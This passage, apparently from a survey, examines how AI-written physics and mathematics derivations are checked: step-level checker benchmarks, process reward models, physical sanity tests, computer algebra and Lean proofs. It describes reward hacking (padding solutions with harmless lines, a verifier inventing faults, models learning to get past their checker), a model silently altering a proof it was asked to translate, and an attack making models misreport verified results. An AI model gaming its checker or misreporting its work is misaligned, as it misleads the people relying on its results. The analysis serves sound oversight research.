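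The valid proofs that the system rejected depended on unstated conventions. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which can be zero under the stated definition but are never zero in the matrices specialists have in mind. Another assumed that a group had a property that people in the field take for granted. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the original conditions of that problem, the system accepted the proof. Physics derivations leave many conventions unstated, so a strict checker would probably raise such objections often.

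Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". The proofs and the experts' comments on them were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training. The same problem could also have affected the main experiment, even though Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned FirstProof. It remains unclear whether a strong model needs such an elaborate procedure.

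### How well checkers judge single steps

*ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), was an early large test of whether models can find the first false step. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, written by open models that are now old. Experts labeled each solution until three agreed. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because five experts couldn't produce three matching labels. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge.

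The labels stop at the first error because people can disagree about whether later steps are correct. If a solver gets x = 2 instead of 3 and then correctly doubles it to 4, one can call the second step valid or wrong. ProcessBench also gave early evidence that solutions with correct answers are more likely to contain errors as problems get harder. The share with a false step was 3.5% on the grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set.

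Hard2Verify uses harder problems and stronger solvers. Its 80 problems come from ten olympiads held since 2024, and the solvers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and judged 780 of them incorrect. The labeling took more than 500 hours, about two and a half per solution. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct at every step.

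The labeling is stricter than in the physics studies. A step counts as incorrect if it lacks sufficient support or depends on an earlier mistake, so steps 4 to 7 of the sphere trace would all be incorrect. A reviewer that assumes the earlier steps are correct, as LOCA's reviewers do, would pass steps 4 to 7 and lose marks under this labeling, even though it was working as designed.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers, and the table gives balanced accuracy for some of them. In the last column, a flawed solution counts as caught only if the checker named the right step.

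| Checker | Single steps | Whole solutions | First false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.525 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.640 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.706 | 0.782 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.558 | 0.668 | 0.418 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.543 | 0.570 | 0.494 |

The weak checkers failed by approving nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps but flagged only about 10% of the incorrect ones. Asking a checker to label every step and taking the first one it flagged often located errors better than asking for the location directly. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the last column rose from 0.525 to 0.661, and GPT-5's rose from 0.706 to 0.767.

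The scores also allow a rough check of how false alarms add up across steps. They imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged at least 5.7% of correct steps. Solutions averaged about nine steps, so if these mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would have flagged around 40% of the fully correct solutions, but it flagged at most about 14%. Its false alarms must therefore have clustered, probably in solutions that also contained real errors, where an extra objection does less harm.

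Models judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly, which makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic. But a checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the share written correctly, so the result only shows that the models did better than approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models.

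These results date from October 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The newer scores from Zhou and colleagues cover only small and medium-sized checkers. Their best, a 20-billion-parameter model trained for checking and then adjusted for strictness, correctly located the error in 37.3% of the flawed Hard2Verify solutions and accepted 81.0% of the correct ones, well below GPT-5's level. The best current checkers are probably better than those in either set of results, since Claude Fable 5 raised few false alarms when it read physics traces one step at a time.

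### Training on step-level feedback

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made the approach well known. People labeled the steps of AI solutions to competition problems, and the researchers trained a model to predict the labels. They then used its scores to choose the best of many attempts at a problem. They released their 800,000 labels, and many later process reward models built on them.

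Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the completions reach the reference answer. This label measures whether the step can lead to the right answer, so a false step can still get a high label. In the race between the sphere and the hoop, a false moment of inertia of ½MR² would get a perfect label, because every sensible completion would still reach the answer that the sphere wins.

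Pandit and colleagues say this is why training on such scores has worked little better than rewarding final answers. Process reward models also generalize poorly to harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) on 2,494 physics problems from Indian entrance-exam materials. GPT-4o compared each attempt with a reference solution and identified the first false step. The reward was the number of that step divided by one more than the total number of steps, or 1 if the attempt had no errors. The sphere trace, with its first error at step 3 of 7, would earn 3/8. GPT-4o also gave the model feedback on the kind of error, and the model tried again.

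Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose for all four models. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 44.8% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 64.4%. Among the remaining wrong answers, calculation errors became less common for three models. Misapplied concepts, the errors most likely to stay coherent, became less common for two models and more common for the other two. Models sometimes misapplied a formula even when the feedback had given them the right one.

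A model trained this way learns to produce whatever gets a high reward. It could raise its reward without fixing anything by adding harmless lines at the start, because they push the first error further back. Twenty true but pointless lines before the sphere trace would raise its reward from 3/8 to 23/28. Jaiswal and colleagues don't report that their models did this, and the training penalized large departures from the original style of writing. They warn that systematic mistakes by GPT-4o would corrupt the reward without showing up in the accuracy figures.

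Training changes which errors remain, even when the reward has no loopholes. Suppose a model's solutions contain 100 algebra slips and 100 false premises, each in a different solution, and the checker catches 95% of the slips but only 20% of the premises. It finds 115 of the 200 errors, or 57.5%. If training removes every error of the sort the checker caught, 5 slips and 80 false premises are left. On new solutions with that mix, the same checker would find only about 24% of the errors. The model has improved, but the number of flags falls faster than the number of errors, so counting flags overstates the improvement.

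The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, the system that nearly got full marks on the Putnam, reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives a score. If training rewarded only an accurate score, the verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score but inventing the faults, much as a solver can reach the right answer by false steps. The developers therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and made its judgment part of the first verifier's reward.

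This discourages made-up objections, but it does less to catch errors that the first verifier never mentions, because the second mainly examines the faults the first one listed. To find out whether training has taught a model to get past its checker, developers need people, or a checker not used in the training, to read some of the model's approved solutions.

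## Physical consistency tests and independent recalculation

A physicist can test the result of a long derivation before reading the steps by checking whether the formula has the right units, whether it reduces to a familiar one in a simple case, and whether a computer gets the same number. These tests often take minutes, even for a forty-page derivation. They can expose a coherent error because they compare the result with something outside the trace. But every test misses some kinds of error, and a test that relies on a false claim from the trace will usually agree with the trace.

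### What each test can reveal

Dimensional analysis compares the units on the two sides of an equation. It catches a missing or repeated physical quantity, such as a length, but not a wrong sign or a wrong pure number. It is also less useful in particle physics, where theorists usually choose units in which the speed of light equals 1, so a missing factor of the speed of light doesn't change the units.

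In a limiting-case test, the physicist takes a quantity to an extreme where the answer is obvious. In the quantum-circuit problem from the first section, fidelity must be 1 at zero noise, so this limit catches the formula that gave 25. It misses the more common wrong answer, a fidelity of 1 at every noise level, which a heavy-noise limit would catch. Testing a known special case works the same way, except that the physicist compares the result with the answer to a problem somebody has already solved. Both tests miss errors that disappear in the case the physicist picks.

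Symmetry tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the direction of the axes or the labels on identical particles, and check that the prediction stays the same. They catch results that depend on an arbitrary choice, but not a wrong coefficient on a term that has the right symmetry. Checking conservation laws catches contributions the solver forgot or counted twice, but a total can balance even if the solver divided it wrongly among the parts.

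Numerical evaluation puts numbers into a formula or simulates the system. It finds algebra mistakes, including the wrong dimensionless factors that dimensional analysis misses, but it doesn't test the premises that go into the program. A second derivation by another route can reveal almost any error except one in a premise that both routes share, but it may take as much work as the first.

### The rolling sphere

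The solver in the earlier example used a cylinder's moment of inertia, ½MR², for a solid sphere. To apply the tests, we write the moment as kMR², which gives a speed of √(2gh/(1 + k)). The trace uses k = 1/2, but the correct value is 2/5.

| Test | Result with k = 1/2 | Result with k = 2/5 | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | m/s | m/s | No |
| Energy per kilogram, forward plus spin | 4.57 + 2.29 = 6.86 J | 4.90 + 1.96 = 6.86 J | No |
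| Limit of zero rotational inertia | √(2gh) | √(2gh) | No |
| Simulation that takes k from the trace | 3.02 m/s, as in the trace | 3.13 m/s, as in the trace | No |
| Race against a solid cylinder | Tie | Sphere wins | Yes |
| Moment recalculated by integration | Disagrees with the trace | Agrees with the trace | Yes |

The solution also passes a symmetry test, because for any k the speed is the same whether the ramp slopes left or right. In the limit of zero rotational inertia, the formula correctly gives the speed of a sliding block. The solution passes this check because the general formula is right and the error is in the value of k the solver put into it.

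A sphere should beat a cylinder in the rolling race because less of its mass is far from the axis, but in the trace they tie. This test is quick and takes no calculation, though it depends on a reviewer thinking to compare the two shapes.

To recalculate the moment, cut the sphere into thin discs at right angles to the axis. A disc at distance z from the center has a squared radius of R² − z², and its moment is half its mass times that squared radius. With ρ for the density, adding up the discs from z = −R to z = R gives

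I = ½πρ ∫ (R² − z²)² dz = (8/15)πρR⁵

The mass is (4/3)πρR³, so I = 2/5 MR².

A second calculation uses symmetry. A sphere has the same moment of inertia about three perpendicular axes through its center, and the three moments add up to twice the mass times the average squared distance from the center. That average is 3/5 R², so each moment is a third of 6/5 MR², which is again 2/5 MR². Both calculations assume that the sphere is solid and uniform, so they would agree on a wrong answer if the sphere in the problem were hollow.

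A simulation can expose the error if it doesn't take the moment of inertia from the trace. For example, a program could pick random points inside the sphere and average their squared distances from the axis. The average would approach 0.4R².

### Why checks must be independent

The simulation that reads k from the trace repeats the solver's mistake because both use the same input. Two checkers can likewise miss the same errors. Suppose a set of derivations contains 100 errors and each checker misses 10. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches, on average, 9 of the 10 errors the first one missed, so only 1 gets past both.

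Now suppose that 8 of the 100 errors are of a kind that both checkers miss. Each checker still misses 10 in total, so it looks as good as before when researchers test it alone. But the two together miss slightly more than 8, and ten checkers with the same blind spot would still miss 8. A much weaker checker that missed 40% of errors, independently of the first, would help more, because it would cut the first checker's 10 misses to 4. Researchers can find out whether two checkers share a blind spot only by running both on the same known errors and counting the ones that both miss.

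There are several reasons to expect models to share blind spots. They learn from many of the same textbooks and papers, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. They also usually read the same trace, with the same framing of the problem, and tend to get the same instructions. If nobody asks whether a calculation answers the right question, several models can approve it for the same reason. This may have happened when models from five companies worked on Hsu's paper.

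Repeated attempts by a single model have even more in common. GPT-5.6 Sol misapplied the center-of-mass argument in all four of its attempts at the exploding projectile, so a majority vote would not have caught the mistake. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 solutions to each of 11 research-level problems, then grade them and choose the best. Its choice was right for 27.3% of the problems, while an average single attempt was right 29.3% of the time. Grading by the same model therefore didn't improve accuracy, but this isn't a direct measure of shared errors, since the model may simply grade badly.

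Hiding the first solver's trace from a second solver makes the check more independent. A second solver who sees only the question "what is the moment of inertia of a solid sphere?" can't copy the first solver's answer, but both can still misread an ambiguous problem in the same way.

### Checking calculations with computer algebra

The problems in that experiment came from *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which has 57 problems in five levels, from undergraduate exercises to steps of research papers. Chung and colleagues observed that experts often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can spot an error. They also encouraged models to check their algebra with Python, but this barely improved the results.

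Gao and colleagues therefore built a separate checker. A language model divides a solution into steps and writes a short program for each calculation. The program runs in SymPy, a computer algebra system, and the model compares the output with the result in the solution. The model reviews each distinct solution ten times in this way, and the checker selects the one with the highest average score. If solutions tie, the model compares them in pairs. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer was correct.

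| How the solution is chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model grades its own solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy checker | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice among the 50 | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the research-level problems, the SymPy checker came close to the best possible choice, but it got only two more problems right than choosing the most common answer did. At level 4, it got one fewer right. The scores also measure how well the checker picks a solution out of 50, which is a different task from judging a single derivation.

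The checker wrote programs for 83% of the steps. SymPy handles ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals well, but approximations only partly. It can't handle general tensor calculations in relativity or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory. The checker sometimes rejected correct solutions because it couldn't verify their more advanced steps.

In one published example, the solver has to find the effective bias of a simulated density, n̄ × max(0, 1 + bδ), where δ is a random fluctuation of typical size σ and the cutoff keeps the density from going negative. The effective bias measures how strongly the average density responds to a slow change in the background. The trace contains a coherent error, in which two integrals are wrong by a factor of σ and later steps use the wrong values consistently. The checker found the errors by recomputing the integrals, and it labeled later steps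 "algebraically consistent" with the wrong values.

Checking a limiting case would have exposed the problem sooner. When σ is very small, the density never comes near zero, so the cutoff has no effect and the effective bias must equal b. The trace's formula instead gives bσ, which goes to zero. This test doesn't identify the false step, but recomputing the integrals does.

The other example is less encouraging. The problem is to calculate how many particles the early universe produces as a period of rapid expansion ends. The solver had one formula for the size of the universe before the end of this period and another for afterward. It needed a certain complex-valued time whose real part was after the end, but it calculated that time from the formula for before the end. The checker approved this step, but its program for the step contained only comments, which the computer ignores, so the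 approval rested only on the language model's judgment.

The checker still rejected the solution because a later step lacked the factor *a*, the size of the universe when the expansion ended. Restoring that factor would not have fixed the earlier mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is far from the correct one and that the verification is less convincing here.

Physical tests would have helped with both mistakes. The trace's answer depends on k/H, where k is a particle's momentum measured on a grid that grows with the universe and H is the rate of expansion. This ratio has no units, so it passes dimensional analysis. But physicists can freely choose the numerical value of the scale factor a, and only k/a has physical meaning. Without the factor of a, the predicted number of particles changes with that choice.

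Even with the factor restored, the formula gives the same number of particles for every mass, while the exact expression in the problem gives zero for massless particles. An approximation can stop being valid before the limit is reached, so this mismatch wouldn't prove the formula wrong, but it would be a good reason to check it again.

### Checks while a model is still reasoning

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations as a model writes them. The program picks out each finished equation, substitutes numbers for the symbols and compares the two sides. If they disagree, it deletes whatever the model wrote after that step, adds a note that the step is wrong without giving the correct result, and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no second model.

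In tests of this method on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts per problem, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Nearly all the improvement came from answers in which the program had found a bad equation, as one would expect if the corrections caused the improvement.

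The program found a bad equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It also flagged many correct answers. About 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers had at least one flag, but only 38% were wrong, which implies that the program flagged at least four in ten of the correct answers. Some of these flags may mark slips that the model later fixed. Others may be false alarms, because the program ignores context. For example, it could reject √(x²y²) = xy in a problem where x and y are always positive. A false alarm does little harm, since the model only has to reconsider one step.

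Coherent errors are harder to detect with this method. Elimelech and colleagues note that a mistaken premise can go undetected if the calculations that follow from it are valid. The program also skips equations with a single symbol on one side, since these are usually definitions, so it would skip I = ½MR², the only false step in the sphere derivation. The researchers mention dimensional checks as a possible extension, but these wouldn't catch that step either.

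### A formula with outside tests

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed a new formula for amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate the probability of a process. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes how its spin lines up with its motion. According to textbooks, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation when there are more than three gluons and exactly one has negative helicity.

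Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the textbook argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument relies on a mathematical choice that makes certain terms vanish, and this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a "half-collinear" way. As in several earlier examples, people had applied a correct result outside its conditions.

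Krys writes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that he used the textbook result throughout a PhD on such amplitudes and had no reason to question it. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the argument, the model found the gap only after a hint. One informal trial is weak evidence, but people and models are likely to share blind spots about claims that every specialist learns as a student.

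The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand, and the last one had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which the negative gluon decays into all the others. It then guessed a formula for any number of gluons n. The formula multiplies n − 2 factors, one for each m from 2 to n − 1:

½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in the brackets, and 2…m stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. The result is always −1, 0 or 1.

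A pattern that fits four cases can still fail later. Straight lines joining points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. The formula therefore needed a proof. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal version of GPT-5.2 reached the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours. This check was not very independent because it used a version of the same model. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand.

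Other tests didn't depend on how the model had found the formula. One used the soft theorem. As the energy of the last gluon goes to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for one fewer gluon, times a known factor. For four gluons, the formula gives ¼[s(1,2) + s(2,3)][s(3,4) + s(4,1)], and for three it gives ½[s(1,2) + s(2,3)]. The first is the second times ½[s(3,4) + s(4,1)], which is the factor the theorem requires.

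This test would miss a wrong constant that multiplied every amplitude, because the constant would cancel. It could also miss a wrong value that occurs only when no gluon has low energy. The physicists also checked several relations between amplitudes with the gluons in different orders, but the old answer of zero satisfies those relations too.

The Berends–Giele recursion is a much stronger test. It builds the amplitude for n gluons from calculations with fewer gluons and is equivalent to summing all the contributing diagrams. It therefore fixes the answer for every n, including any constant. The published proof shows that the guessed formula satisfies the recursion, so a specialist can verify the formula without trusting GPT-5.2 Pro.

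Adapting the recursion to half-collinear momenta and choosing a rule for denominators that reach zero still required judgment. The paper uses the standard rule but mentions that other physicists have considered different ones for this kind of spacetime. A test that uses the same rule can't show whether it was the right choice. The paper reports that some of the consistency checks succeeded but says the details will appear elsewhere.

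No test could show that the result matters for physics, either. The special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, and doesn't occur in ordinary spacetime. The authors hope the formula will resolve a puzzle in a simplified version of the theory, but they don't claim that it does.

Later work provides some independent support. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude by a different route, a calculation in curved spacetime. However, it covers only four gluons in this comparison and also uses the standard rule for the denominators. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to gravity and derives a formula in two ways, from a recursion and from a symmetry. The symmetry argument needs extra assumptions, and the agreement between the two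 derivations supports them. But the same team did both calculations with help from OpenAI's models, so the two are less independent than they look.

Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told OpenAI that the gluon paper provides a template for validating insights from language models. The template works when an established procedure determines the answer and only a simple formula is missing. Hsu had no such procedure, because the open question was which criterion to use.

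## Machine-checked proof in physics

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step in a proof follows from what came before. The author writes the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language such as Lean. Formalization means rewriting an ordinary claim and its proof in such a language. A computer algebra system can confirm that two expressions are equal, but a proof assistant can check a whole argument, including whether each theorem's conditions hold where the proof uses it.

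### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by mechanically confirming that the object has the right type.

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, including those written by a search program or a language model. This makes formalization attractive for scalable oversight, because a simple and reliable checker can verify a proof that nobody could have found or even read. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, but the kernel is small enough for people to inspect.

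An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing the keyword "sorry", or can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts as true without proof. Lean can list every gap and added axiom that a theorem depends on, even in a long file.

### The rolling sphere in Lean

Take the correct result for the rolling sphere, a speed of √(10gh/7) after a drop of height h. One way to state it in Lean is:

```
theorem sphere_speed (M R g h v ω I : ℝ)
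  (hM : 0 < M) (hR : 0 < R)
  (energy : M*g*h = M*v^2/2 + I*ω^2/2)
  (rolling : ω = v/R)
  (moment : I = 2/5*M*R^2) :
  v^2 = 10/7*g*h
```

The first line declares seven real numbers. The lines in brackets below it are assumptions, and the last line is the conclusion. Even for this claim, the author has to make several choices:

- The quantities are plain numbers without units, so Lean would not object to adding a mass to a length.
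- The conclusion is about v², because nothing in the statement rules out a negative v.
- The radius has to be positive. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so for R = 0 the assumptions would give v² = 2gh and the theorem would be false.
- Energy conservation is an assumption here. A longer version could derive it from Newton's laws and the forces on the sphere.
- The word "sphere" appears only in the theorem's name, which has no effect on the proof. All that Lean has to go on is the line for the moment of inertia.

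That last choice lets a coherent error through. If the assumption uses the cylinder's 1/2 instead of 2/5, and the conclusion is changed to v² = 4/3 gh, the theorem is still true. Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "sphere_speed", because the speed does follow from the assumptions. But the false claim is in a short list of assumptions instead of in the middle of a derivation, so a physicist knows where to look for it.

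Anyone relying on a formalized result therefore has three questions to answer:

1. Is the proof valid?
2. Does the formal statement say what the physicist meant?
3. Do the assumptions hold in nature?

Lean checks only whether a derivation is valid, so it would accept one like Hsu's, in which a correctly derived criterion tests the wrong property. It also cannot determine whether a real ball on a steep, slippery ramp rolls without slipping.

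### An error that survived for twenty years

Checking validity alone can expose mistakes that specialists have missed. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath wanted to add some standard results to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean. He chose a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel because he expected it to be easy to formalize and probably correct. The paper's main theorem on stability turned out to be false, as he reports in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026).

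The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex numbers at each point of spacetime. The two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension, has two, Φ₁ and Φ₂. The potential V gives the energy of each combination of values. A stable potential, in the sense used here, is one that is bounded from below:

there is a number c such that, for all Φ₁ and Φ₂, c ≤ V(Φ₁, Φ₂)

If there were no such number, the fields could keep lowering their energy forever. This condition is hard to test directly, so physicists look for a simpler equivalent. The 2006 paper separates the overall size of the fields, K = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖², from a vector k of length at most 1 that describes how the two doublets compare. The potential then becomes

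V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

where J₂ comes from the mass terms and J₄ from the terms of fourth order in the fields. The paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when the following holds, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C:

for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0

Stability requires a single lower bound on the potential that holds for every k. Condition C guarantees only a separate lower bound for each k, which makes the claim seem plausible. For fixed k, the potential is a quadratic in K, and if J₄ is positive, its lowest value is −J₂²/(4J₄) when J₂ is negative and 0 otherwise. These lowest values could decrease without limit as k varies.

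They do so in Tooby-Smith's counterexample:

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

Here J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 because k has length at most 1, so condition C holds. But for k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) with a small angle t, the lowest value of V is about −100 at t = 0.1 and about −10,000 at t = 0.01. It keeps falling without limit as t shrinks, so the potential is unbounded below.

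Checking any number of directions one at a time would not have exposed the mistake, because the potential has a lower bound in each direction. A Lean proof that condition C implies stability must include one c that works for every k, and no such c exists for this potential. Tooby-Smith also proved a correct replacement. The potential is stable exactly when J₄ is never negative and there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. This c limits how far the potential can fall in any direction.

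The error changed little in practice. Condition C is still necessary for stability, and it is insufficient only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists consider only the fourth-order terms when they study stability, and the error does not affect their conclusions. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. The reference list of the 2006 paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, now includes his paper.

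He believes this is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found through formalization. The paper was also one of the first of its kind that anyone tried to formalize, so he worries that the literature contains many more errors. One case can't support an estimate of how many, but he hadn't picked the paper because it looked suspicious. He also wrote and checked the formal statements without extensive use of AI, so a person who knew the physics had compared each one with its intended meaning.

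### When Lean checks a different proof

AI models now do much of this translation, and a model may produce a valid Lean proof that isn't the argument it was asked to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the proof the user wanted to check is still wrong.

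If a model repairs the first false step while translating a derivation into Lean, the resulting certificate applies to the repaired version, so a physicist can't use it to check the original. Sun's system for reviewing written proofs has a rule against replacing the original inference, but a request for Lean code that compiles does not include one.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, with both a written version and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result.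 A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different form in Lean and is proved by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the final theorem can therefore rely on it, but the Lean code doesn't justify using the written lemma in another calculation, because Lean never checked the version with m + 4.

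A certificate covers the written argument only if every definition, lemma and step is translated faithfully. Bastounis and colleagues argue that, in general, this translation is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. Their result means that no translator can be right on all possible mathematical texts, so somebody still has to compare the translation with the original. It doesn't rule out a translator that works well on most real papers.

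That comparison is slow when the written proof is hard to read. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts as *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the unformalized results could contain errors.

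### The Yang–Mills claim

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a result much closer to particle physics. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions agree very well with experiment, but mathematicians have never proved that the exact theory exists in four dimensions. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that it exists and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

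OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles such as quarks. Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the announcement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. OpenAI dated the written proof to September 9 and the completed Lean formalization to October 16. It also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model".

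OpenAI gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, who approved the pure Yang–Mills result on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how they checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. This division of labor was sensible because Lean's kernel can check the code but not whether the final statement is the right one.

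The dispute is about that statement. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper notes that it proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. Physicists can define the theory in a finite box and then take this limit by letting the box grow. If the limit isn't unique, different ways of enlarging the box might lead to different theories.

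A compactness argument proves that some selection of terms from a sequence converges, without determining which selection or what its limit is like. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … does not converge, but taking every other term gives a sequence that converges to 1 or to −1, depending on the starting term. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory. He argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore extremely misleading.

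Mint reports that the committee considers the existence part solved. Woit thinks the proof does not establish enough properties of the limit. The exception in the problem statement makes the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle, since the answer depends on which properties the proof establishes and whether they are enough. A successful Lean check is not evidence for either side, because both could accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether it answers the question.

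Formal statements of this problem are also easy to get wrong. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection unconnected with OpenAI's proof, includes one, but its developers warn that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it. Until September 2026, the statement's requirements also contradicted each other, so no theory could meet them. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about "every theory that meets these requirements". The developers call the statement a sketch and ask for help replacing it.

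In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, written after the committee had published the full manuscript, Woit notes that the theory described as a "completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field and no account of how its symmetries break. Without these, it can't describe the known particles, even if every theorem about it is correct. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but anyone can check whether the theory includes a Higgs field. He also calls the committee's assessments of this theory and of quantum chromodynamics highly incomplete.

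Witten called the pure Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but said it probably won't change how physicists work. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told HeadTopics that the result shows what models can do when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down. He said neither is true of quantum gravity, because physicists first have to choose the right principles.

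### Answers that misstate what the software verified

Errors can also enter after verification, when a result is put into words. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies systems in which a language model turns a question into a logical formula, a solver decides the formula, and the model reports the outcome to the user. The solver can supply a certificate for its verdict on the formula, but that certificate doesn't cover the model's report.

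In tests on five open models, misleading text in a model's input could make it tell the user the opposite of the verified conclusion, sometimes while it restated the solver's verdict correctly. The tests used deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often models misreport results in ordinary use. The most reliable remedy was to have a program derive the conclusion directly from the verdict. This works for yes-or-no questions, but a program can't explain what a theorem means for physics.

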